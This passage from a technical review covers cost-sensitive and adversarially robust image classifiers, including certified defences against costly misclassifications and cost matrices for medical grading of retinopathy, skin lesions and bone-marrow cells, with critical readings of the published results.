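Zhang and Evans compared their training with Wong and Kolter's, which guards against all mistakes equally. On the MNIST digits, each pixel could change by up to 0.2 on a scale from black (0) to white (1). On CIFAR-10 the limit was 2/255, or two of the 255 steps of brightness. The last two columns give the cost-sensitive robust error:

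| Costly mistakes | Ordinary error, equal protection | Ordinary error, cost-sensitive | Robust error, equal protection | Robust error, cost-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST** | | | | |
| 4 to 9 | 3.39% | 3.00% | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| 8 to any digit | 3.39% | 3.37% | 22.28% | 5.75% |
| Any digit to 1 | 3.39% | 3.29% | 2.23% | 0.14% |
| Even digit to any digit | 3.39% | 2.82% | 13.13% | 9.44% |
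| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| Frog to bird | 31.80% | 27.88% | 19.90% | 1.20% |
| Dog to any class | 31.80% | 30.69% | 57.20% | 28.90% |
| Animal to vehicle | 31.80% | 26.65% | 16.67% | 7.42% |
| Vehicle to animal | 31.80% | 27.60% | 12.07% | 8.00% |

The gain is largest when training protects against only a few kinds of mistake. Protecting against one kind cut the robust error by about 90% or more in the two single-pair rows, while protecting all the even digits cut it by only 28%. Before the cost-sensitive training, protection also varied a lot between pairs. Only 0.26% of the 1s lacked a guarantee against being misclassified as a 9, while about 10% of the 9s lacked one against being misclassified as a 4. Like ordinary mistakes, successful attacks seem most likely between classes that look alike.

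In these tests, the cost-sensitive networks were no less accurate than those trained for equal protection, but both were much less accurate than an ordinary network. Their error rate on CIFAR-10 was around 27%, while Olmo and colleagues' ordinary ResNet, a larger network, had about 8%. Zhang and Evans allowed for such losses when they chose α, accepting any setting with an error below 4% on MNIST or 35% on CIFAR-10.

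They also tried costs inspired by cheque fraud. Turning a small digit into a larger one costs the square of the difference, and the reverse costs only 0.1. One of the networks they tested had learned from these costs in the usual way, without any protection against attack:

| Training | Error rate | Average cost without attack | Robust cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.91% | 0.054 | 85.197 |
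| Cost-sensitive, no protection | 2.57% | 0.016 | 85.197 |
| Equal protection | 3.49% | 0.252 | 1.982 |
| Cost-sensitive protection | 3.38% | 0.060 | 0.915 |

Zhang and Evans conclude that ordinary cost-sensitive training does nothing against attacks, but the two identical figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Given the number of test pictures of each digit, 85.197 is the highest possible robust cost, so the method couldn't rule out any costly change for any picture. The triangles are very loose for networks that haven't trained with them, so both networks might get the same figure even if one were harder to attack. Running real attacks on both networks would settle the question.

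The third column of the table matters to anyone who expects few attacks. Equal protection made the average cost without attack almost five times as high, while cost-sensitive protection barely changed it. The cost matrix therefore helped on ordinary pictures too, at least for this task.

The experiments used small networks and small images, and Zhang and Evans say their technique can't yet handle realistic ones. The cost matrices were also invented, since an attacker would have little reason to make a classifier mistake a frog for a bird.

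### Certificates for larger networks

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, use randomized smoothing, which works with larger networks. This method makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, and takes the network's most common classification as the final answer. A small change to the original picture can only slightly change the share of copies that receive each classification, so a clear majority is hard to overturn.

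Let p be the true class's share of the votes and q the share of the runner-up. If σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, no change with an ℓ2 size below the following radius can alter the answer:

Radius = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

To calculate a radius for costly mistakes alone, Xin and colleagues replace the runner-up with the costly class that has the most votes. Suppose σ is 0.5 and a picture of a person gets 70% of its votes for "person", 25% for "kangaroo" and 5% for "tree". The standard radius is 0.25 × (0.52 + 0.67) = 0.30. If only "tree" is costly, the radius for costly mistakes is 0.25 × (0.52 + 1.64) = 0.54. An attack of size 0.5 might therefore change the answer to "kangaroo", but not to "tree".

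Computing the true shares would require infinitely many noisy copies, so the program uses a cautious estimate from a limited number. The guarantee therefore holds only with a chosen level of confidence, and it applies only to the vote, not to the network's answer for a single picture. Zhang and Evans's guarantee does not depend on chance. A radius of 0.5 covers every change that Zhang and Evans allowed on CIFAR-10, and others besides. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and changing each by 2/255, the most they allowed, gives an ℓ2 size of 0.43.

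This certificate works with any trained network, but Xin and colleagues also propose a training method called Margin-CS. It trains on noisy pictures with cross-entropy and adds a penalty when the radius is too small, with more weight on costlier mistakes. They compared it with four methods that protect against all mistakes equally, and with versions of three of these that simply give more weight to pictures from the sensitive classes. The figures are the shares of sensitive CIFAR-10 pictures with a correct answer and a radius above 0.5:

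| Costly mistakes | Best equal protection | Best with extra weight | Margin-CS | Accuracy of Margin-CS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class to any other | 27.3% | 53.5% | 54.8% | 67.5% |
| Several classes to any other | 30.2% | 43.3% | 46.8% | 67.3% |
| One class to several others | 45.2% | 75.3% | 80.4% | 67.5% |
| One class to one other | 58.0% | 80.4% | 92.4% | 67.3% |

Most of the improvement in every row comes from giving sensitive pictures more weight. Margin-CS adds little when any mistake on a class is costly, but it adds 12 points when only one kind of mistake is. Accuracy was slightly higher than with equal protection, but still far below that of ordinary networks. On Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, protecting one class raised the certified share from 64.6% to 81.1% and lowered accuracy from 80.3% to 79.6%.

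Xin and colleagues also report robust costs, but some contradict the certified shares. When only one kind of mistake has a cost, the robust cost should rise with the share of pictures that lack a certificate. In their CIFAR-10 results, however, a method that leaves 49.6% of the pictures uncertified has a robust cost of 0.18, while another that leaves only 19.6% uncertified has a robust cost of 0.31. The certified shares are therefore safer to compare.

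For one kind of costly mistake on cat pictures, at a radius of 0.25, Zhang and Evans's older training method certified 92.4% of the pictures and had an overall accuracy of 61.2%. Margin-CS certified 93.5% and had an accuracy of 80.9%. Much of the older method's loss in accuracy therefore came from its technique and small networks rather than from the guarantee itself.

Xin and colleagues also tested the method on HAM10k, a set of skin lesion pictures, where they made calling a malignant lesion benign count ten times as much as the reverse. Margin-CS certified 34.4% of the sensitive pictures, compared with 21.1% for the best method giving equal protection, at about the same accuracy. With only two classes, the only wrong answer is also the runner-up, so the cost-sensitive radius equals the standard one and the whole gain comes from the training. Even without an attack, the network recognised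 only 41.3% of the malignant lesions, which would be a more urgent problem for a clinic than attacks.

### How to test severity and robustness together

A useful test would report each network's accuracy and the severity of its mistakes on ordinary pictures, on changed pictures and under attack. The tester should decide in advance how severe each kind of mistake is, and choose all settings using pictures that are not in the test. The tester should also compare any network trained to make milder mistakes with an ordinary one of the same design, trained for just as long.

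For changed pictures, the tester can draw a separate histogram of severity for each kind of damage. Deliberate attacks need new runs, because a standard attack succeeds as soon as it finds any wrong answer. It may get a person labelled "kangaroo" and never try "tree", even if "tree" is a worse mistake, so rescoring its results by severity would make the network look safer than it is. The tester should start with the most severe wrong answer for each picture and search for a change that produces it, then try the next most severe if the search fails. The severity of the first success for each picture goes into the average. With 1,000 classes this takes too long, but the tester can group the classes by the action they lead to and attack each group as a whole.

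Attacks give a lower bound on how many images an attacker could get severely misclassified, and certificates give an upper bound. Suppose attacks make the classifier label 60 of 1,000 pictures of people as trees, and a certificate rules this out for 850. An attacker could then cause this mistake on between 60 and 150 of the pictures. A failed attack proves little, since a better one may succeed, and a missing certificate doesn't prove that an attack exists.

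The attack should also target the whole system, including the decision rule. With the driving costs used above, the minimum-expected-cost rule brakes whenever the probability of a person is at least 4.8%. To hide a person from this rule, an attacker has to push that probability below 4.8% instead of 50%, which means lowering the score for "person" by a further 3 relative to "no person". This gives some protection, but very little against an attack that can move scores by 20. The rule also makes a false alarm easier to cause by the same amount, and a false alarm is enough for an attacker who wants to stop traffic.

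## Applying the method to medical images

In medicine, a misclassified image can leave a cancer untreated or send a healthy person to surgery. Anyone who wants a classifier to make milder mistakes has to decide how serious each kind of mistake is, choose a method that uses those ratings, measure the result, and check whether the new classifier does harm that the old one didn't.

### Ordered grades and squared distance

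Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina, and it can end in blindness. Doctors grade it from 0 (no disease) through 1 (mild), 2 (moderate) and 3 (severe) to 4 (proliferative), when new blood vessels grow and the retina may detach. Because the grades have an order, researchers often set the cost of a mistake to the square of the distance between the true grade i and the predicted grade j:

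Cᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Mistaking grade 4 for grade 3 then costs 1, and mistaking it for grade 0 costs 16. Galdran, Dolz and colleagues (2020), in *Cost-Sensitive Regularization for Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Eye Fundus Images*, chose this cost because it suits quadratic-weighted kappa, a popular score for the task. *DR|GRADUATE* (2019), by Araújo and colleagues, gives the formula:

κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / 16

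O is the confusion matrix. E is the confusion matrix we would expect if the network predicted each grade as often as it does, but independently of the image. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0. The costs come from a metric and were not derived from patient outcomes.

Araújo and colleagues warn that the most common grades dominate kappa. In one sample of 1,813 specialist-graded images, 1,478 showed healthy eyes and only 16 showed proliferative disease. Grading all 16 as healthy would add 256 to the total squared cost, the same as grading 64 healthy eyes as moderately diseased.

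### When a middle grade is a good answer

Suppose a network assigns probabilities of 0.45, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25 to grades 0 to 4. Grade 0 is the most probable, but its expected cost is 0.05 × 1 + 0.10 × 4 + 0.15 × 9 + 0.25 × 16 = 5.8. The minimum-expected-cost rule picks grade 2, which has a probability of only 0.10 but an expected cost of 0.45 × 4 + 0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 3.0. When the cost is the squared distance between grades, the grade nearest to the probability-weighted average, here 1.7, always has the lowest expected cost.

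A compromise like this can be useful when the probable grades are next to each other. If grades 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, the rule again picks grade 2, even though grade 1 is the most probable. That answer is at most one grade off, and its expected cost is only 0.7.

In the first example, the network splits its probability between a healthy eye and advanced disease. The cause may be a faint line that is either a new blood vessel or a flaw in the picture. A doctor who sees only "grade 2" can't tell this, and might book a routine appointment for a patient who needs urgent treatment. Reporting grade 2 as a compromise does little harm if the clinic sends everyone with grade 2 or above to a specialist straight away. Otherwise, the program should show both possibilities and refer the patient. A high expected cost for the best answer, such as 3.0 instead of 0.7, is a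 simple warning sign of a split.

### How tolerance for doctors' mistakes can hide disease

Galdran and colleagues first trained a network to minimise the expected squared cost alone. It assigned every image grade 0 or grade 2, which they attribute to having few training images with the other grades. They then added the cost to an ordinary loss, which raised kappa on a large public test set by 0.8 to 2.7 points, depending on the loss.

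Galdran and colleagues also tried to allow for unreliable labels by lowering the penalty for mistakes that specialists often make. Individual specialists had called 58 of 125 mild cases healthy when their consensus was grade 1. Under the researchers' formula, the penalty is 0.27 for calling a mild case healthy and 0.50 for calling a healthy eye mild. Even the correct answer for a mild case has a penalty of 0.25, so the penalty term hardly discourages the network from missing mild disease, though the ordinary loss still does.

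Their best network had a kappa of 78.7, compared with 74.0 for the network of Araújo and colleagues. But it missed more disease than that network or another earlier one, Bira-Net:

| Network | Healthy eyes called diseased | Mild disease called healthy | Moderate disease called healthy | Proliferative disease called healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Araújo and colleagues | 19% | 35% | 11% | 2% |
| Bira-Net | 21% | 51% | 16% | 0% |
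| Galdran and colleagues | 3% | 68% | 26% | 7% |

The three networks differ in more than their costs, so the cost matrix may not be responsible. Still, a clinic that chose between the first and third networks by kappa would get far fewer false alarms but more than twice as many missed cases of moderate disease. Galdran and colleagues consider it an advantage that their network's mistakes resemble those of specialists. The resemblance makes the mistakes easier to understand, but it doesn't reduce the harm to a patient whose disease is missed.

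### Making missed disease cost more than a false alarm

*Deep Neural Networks with Ordinal Loss for Medical Applications* (Dvora, Haba and Singer, June 2026) presents a loss that can penalize underestimating a disease's grade more than overestimating it. In the asymmetric cost matrix, the penalty is 2 + 2d for overestimating by d grades and 4 + 4d for underestimating by d grades. Calling a grade 4 case healthy therefore has a penalty of 20, while calling a healthy case grade 4 has a penalty of 10. The paper also uses a symmetric matrix, in which the penalty is 2 + 2d in both directions.

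The choice of matrix matters a great deal for the split diagnosis. These are the expected costs for the same five probabilities, with the cheapest answer in bold:

| Answer | Squared distance | Symmetric matrix | Asymmetric matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 0 | 5.8 | **4.5** | 9.0 |
| Grade 1 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 8.4 |
| Grade 2 | **3.0** | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| Grade 3 | 4.6 | 5.3 | 6.3 |
| Grade 4 | 8.2 | 6.1 | **6.1** |

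All three matrices look sensible, yet one leads to "healthy", one to "moderate" and one to "proliferative".

The loss of Dvora and colleagues, ordinal cross-entropy, first divides all costs by the largest. It then adds a penalty for each wrong grade to ordinary cross-entropy. If the true grade is i, the loss for an image is:

Loss = −ln pᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ ln(1 − pⱼ), with j running over the wrong grades

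Suppose the true grade is 4 and the network gives it a probability of 0.2. If grade 3 gets 0.7 and grade 0 gets 0.1, the loss is 2.20. If those two probabilities are swapped, the loss rises to 2.86.

Dvora and colleagues tested the loss on APTOS 2019, a set of 3,662 retinal images, about half of them healthy. They trained three kinds of network five times each, holding out a different fifth of the images each time. This table gives the average cost per image under the asymmetric matrix. The soft labels here favour grades close to the true one:

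| Network | Cross-entropy | Soft labels | Ordinal cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 1.883 | 1.742 | 1.755 |
| InceptionV3 | 1.900 | 1.917 | 1.860 |
| VGG19 | 2.068 | 2.246 | 2.054 |

The cost was 7%, 2% and 1% lower than with cross-entropy. With the symmetric matrix, ordinal cross-entropy did slightly worse than cross-entropy on InceptionV3. According to calculations from the published accuracy, average distance and cost, the cost of underestimates fell by roughly 3% to 10%, and the cost of overestimates rose by roughly 7% to 9%. The loss therefore shifted mistakes in the intended direction, but only slightly.

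Dvora and colleagues did not apply the minimum-expected-cost rule to the cross-entropy networks, which would have been the obvious comparison. Those networks did not use the costs in training or when choosing an answer. Dvora and colleagues also claim better calibration in the abstract, but they don't include a measure of it in the results.

### Skin lesions: the same number of mistakes

Skin lesions have no single order, but doctors arrange them in a tree of diagnoses. *H2EDL* (Liu and Zhuang, August 2026) uses such a tree to train a network that can show where in the tree its prediction becomes uncertain. At each fork, every branch starts with the same small weight, and the network adds evidence to the branches it rates more likely. If two branches start at 1 each and the network adds 6 to the first, the first has a probability of 7/8. The uncertainty at the fork is the combined starting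 weight divided by the final total, here 2/8. With no evidence, the probabilities would be equal and the uncertainty would be 1. The network multiplies the probabilities along each path, as in hierarchical cross-entropy.

Liu and Zhuang tested H2EDL on DERM12345, a set of skin images with 40 diagnoses in a four-level tree, and trained each network three times. H2EDL's balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the individual diagnoses, was 32.1%, compared with 32.9% for cross-entropy. None of the methods they compared clearly reduced the number of mistakes. One early choice between four broad groups accounted for 70% to 74% of the errors, and all the methods handled it about equally badly. When Liu and Zhuang supplied the right group, accuracy rose from about 57% to 79% with every method.

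The methods differed more in the kinds of mistakes they made. At the two middle levels of the tree, H2EDL had a balanced accuracy of 59.3% and 48.1%, while cross-entropy had 55.5% and 45.1%. H2EDL's calibration error was also about half as large (16.4% against 31.4%). Liu and Zhuang report that its wrong answers were more often in the right broad group, but the effect was smaller than on aircraft pictures. There, 46.2% of H2EDL's wrong answers named the right manufacturer, compared with 38.9% for cross-entropy. On the skin images, only 30.0% of H2EDL's wrong answers were in the right group at the upper of the two middle levels.

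The tree also lets a network learn from incomplete records. A hospital may have confirmed that a lesion belongs to a broad group without recording the exact diagnosis. When Liu and Zhuang reduced three quarters of the training labels to the broadest level, H2EDL's balanced accuracy at that level fell by 0.4 points. An ordinary network's fell by 3.8 points when those images were discarded, although its accuracy on exact diagnoses remained slightly higher than H2EDL's.

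Liu and Zhuang point out that calling a melanoma benign is much worse than confusing two kinds of mole. But their measure of severity depends only on how early the network chooses a wrong branch in the tree, so it gives a missed melanoma the same score as a false alarm. A clinic would also need to know how many melanomas each network called benign.

### Bone-marrow cells: fewer mistakes, but hardly milder

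To diagnose blood diseases, specialists count the cells of each type in a bone marrow sample. Each cell belongs to a lineage, such as the one that produces red blood cells, and healthy cells mature through a series of stages. Confusing two neighbouring stages is a mild mistake, while assigning a cell to the wrong lineage is a severe one.

Bozorgpour, Schüffler and colleagues (2026), in *HemaHier*, published a method in September that multiplies the probability of each lineage by the probability of each cell type within it. The network also learns to place healthy cells on a scale from 0 (immature) to 1 (mature). Bozorgpour and colleagues tested it on three sets of cell images, in five rounds each. All methods used the same trained image network, which stayed frozen, so only the final layers differed:

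| Images | Errors per 1,000 cells, ordinary | Errors per 1,000 cells, HemaHier | Wrong lineage per 1,000, ordinary | Wrong lineage per 1,000, HemaHier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKA1 (8,566 cells) | 279 | 260 | 100 | 95 |
| UKA2 (9,118 cells) | 116 | 105 | 36 | 31 |
| MLLv1 (171,374 cells) | 185 | 158 | 127 | 106 |

Bozorgpour and colleagues also divide the errors by severity, from confusing neighbouring stages to assigning the wrong lineage, and conclude that HemaHier's errors are "fewer and milder". They are clearly fewer, but the share that were wrong lineages barely changed. It was 69% for the ordinary network and 67% for HemaHier on MLLv1, and it rose from 36% to 37% on UKA1. Most of the benefit therefore came from making fewer errors, though patients still benefit from the drop in severe ones.

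Adapting the image network itself helped more. Adding a small number of trainable parameters to it reduced the ordinary classifier's wrong-lineage errors on MLLv1 from 127 to 88 per 1,000, without using the tree. Adding HemaHier to the adapted network reduced them only slightly further, to 84. With the frozen network, HemaHier's balanced accuracy was lower than the ordinary classifier's on all three sets, by up to 1.8 points, so it may have recognised some cell types less often.

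Experts defined the lineages and stages, so HemaHier's severity scale has more medical input than the cost matrix of Dvora and colleagues. But the scale gives a moderate penalty to any confusion between an abnormal cell and a healthy one of the same lineage. That could be too lenient, because doctors are often looking for abnormal cells. Clinicians did not rate the networks' mistakes in any of these three studies, and none of the studies measured patient outcomes.

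### How many false alarms for each missed cancer?

The exchange is easier to see when researchers publish both counts. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Risk-Calibrated Learning*, multiply an image's cross-entropy by 20 if the network currently calls a malignant lesion benign, and by 5 if it makes the opposite mistake. They chose these penalties themselves. On a standard set of skin images, they compared their loss with focal loss, which gives more weight to images that the network finds hard:

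| Loss | Malignant lesions missed, of 307 | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal loss | 121 | 176 | 80.9% |
| Risk-calibrated loss | 56 | 252 | 76.1% |

The error counts show that the network found 65 more malignant lesions and raised 76 more false alarms, which seems a good exchange, but they don't match the accuracies. The counts for focal loss, including confusions within the benign and malignant groups, add up to 410 errors, whereas an accuracy of 80.9% on the roughly 1,500 test images would mean about 290. If the accuracies are right, false alarms probably rose by about 140, or roughly two for each extra malignant lesion found.

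When Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates removed the extra penalty for false alarms, the network missed only 3.6% of malignant lesions, but it called most lesions malignant. In their largest reported improvement, on prostate tissue, one network's share of missed cancers fell from 10.7% to 0.8%, but its accuracy at grading the tissue also fell, from 71.1% to 57.8%. They consider the burden of extra checks negligible compared with a missed cancer, although they also warn of unnecessary biopsies and of doctors who stop responding to alarms.

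### Asking patients and doctors

The right exchange rate depends on how people value the two mistakes. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) traces the idea of weighing clinical errors by their costs back to Pauker and Kassirer, but someone still has to supply those costs. In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, a study that did not involve AI, Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013) asked 72 patients and 50 healthcare professionals to choose between two scans for bowel cancer. One was a standard scan, and the other would find one more cancer among 5,000 people but raise more false alarms, each leading to an unnecessary colonoscopy. The researchers varied the number of extra false alarms across questions, in random order, to find the highest number each participant would accept.

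The median professional accepted 1,250 extra false alarms to detect one extra cancer, and the median patient accepted 4,250, the highest number offered. To detect one extra polyp, a growth that can become cancerous, they accepted 6 and 22 respectively.

If a missed cancer is 1,250 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for a colonoscopy is a cancer probability of about 0.08%. With the patients' figure of 4,250, it is about 0.02%. The average person in the survey had a 0.2% chance of cancer, so both groups' answers imply that everyone with an average risk should skip the scan and have a colonoscopy. They probably didn't mean this. Boone and colleagues had told participants that one colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel, so 4,250 unnecessary ones would cause eight or nine perforations. About a third of the people who initially accepted any number of false alarms changed their minds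 after seeing slides that stressed the harms. The ratio people give therefore depends on who they are and how the researchers explain the consequences.

In *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier using rewards and penalties that three dermatologists agreed on for every combination of true and predicted diagnosis. The heaviest penalties were for missing dangerous cancers. A small network learned to predict the reward for each diagnosis from the output of an ordinary classifier, and chose the diagnosis with the highest predicted reward.

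On 1,511 test images, the classifier recognised 79.5% of melanomas, up from 61.4%, so it missed about 35 of 171 instead of 66. It also missed seven fewer basal cell carcinomas, a less deadly cancer. But its total errors rose from 298 to 333, because it made about 73 more mistakes on the other five diagnoses. Barata and colleagues average accuracy over the diagnoses, which gives rare cancers as much weight as common moles, so they describe it as maintained.

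They also tested whether the classifier helped doctors by having 89 dermatologists assess test images with and without its suggestions. The dermatologists diagnosed 68.0% of images correctly without help, 75.3% with the ordinary classifier and 79.9% with the one trained on rewards. They chose the best treatment 57.4%, 61.7% and 65.3% of the time, respectively. However, four of every ten images they saw showed a cancer or precancerous lesion, compared with about two in ten in the full test set. False alarms would matter more in a clinic where most lesions are harmless.

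Changing the decision threshold requires no further training, and it worked about as well as training on rewards, or better. Ten experts supplied rewards and probability thresholds for several situations. When the only options were to remove a lesion or leave it, thresholds led to the removal of 88.9% of malignant lesions and rewards to 88.0%. When local treatment was also an option, thresholds led to the wrong treatment for 5.2% of the 307 malignant lesions, compared with 13.4% for rewards and 21.8% for following the most probable diagnosis.

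Rewards did better in a simulation with 524 patients who had many moles. Their 7,375 lesions included 55 early melanomas:

| Decision method | Melanomas removed | Patients losing more than three benign lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable diagnosis | 5 | 2 |
| Experts' median thresholds | 14 | 13 |
| Experts' lowest thresholds | 27 | 98 |
| Rewards | 34 | 23 |

The comparison gives the reward method an advantage, because Barata and colleagues trained it on other patients from the same group, while the thresholds relied on a classifier trained on a different collection. The reward method would also have monitored 11 more of the melanomas, which the experts considered acceptable for such early cases, and left 10 alone.

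The method's main burden is follow-up, which a count of removals doesn't include. It would have monitored 3,045 benign lesions, almost six per patient, and each would need another examination. The rewards came only from doctors, so they don't show whether patients would accept so much monitoring. Because the decisions were simulated on stored images, nobody knows how many patients would have come back for the follow-up, or whether finding the melanomas earlier would have saved lives.
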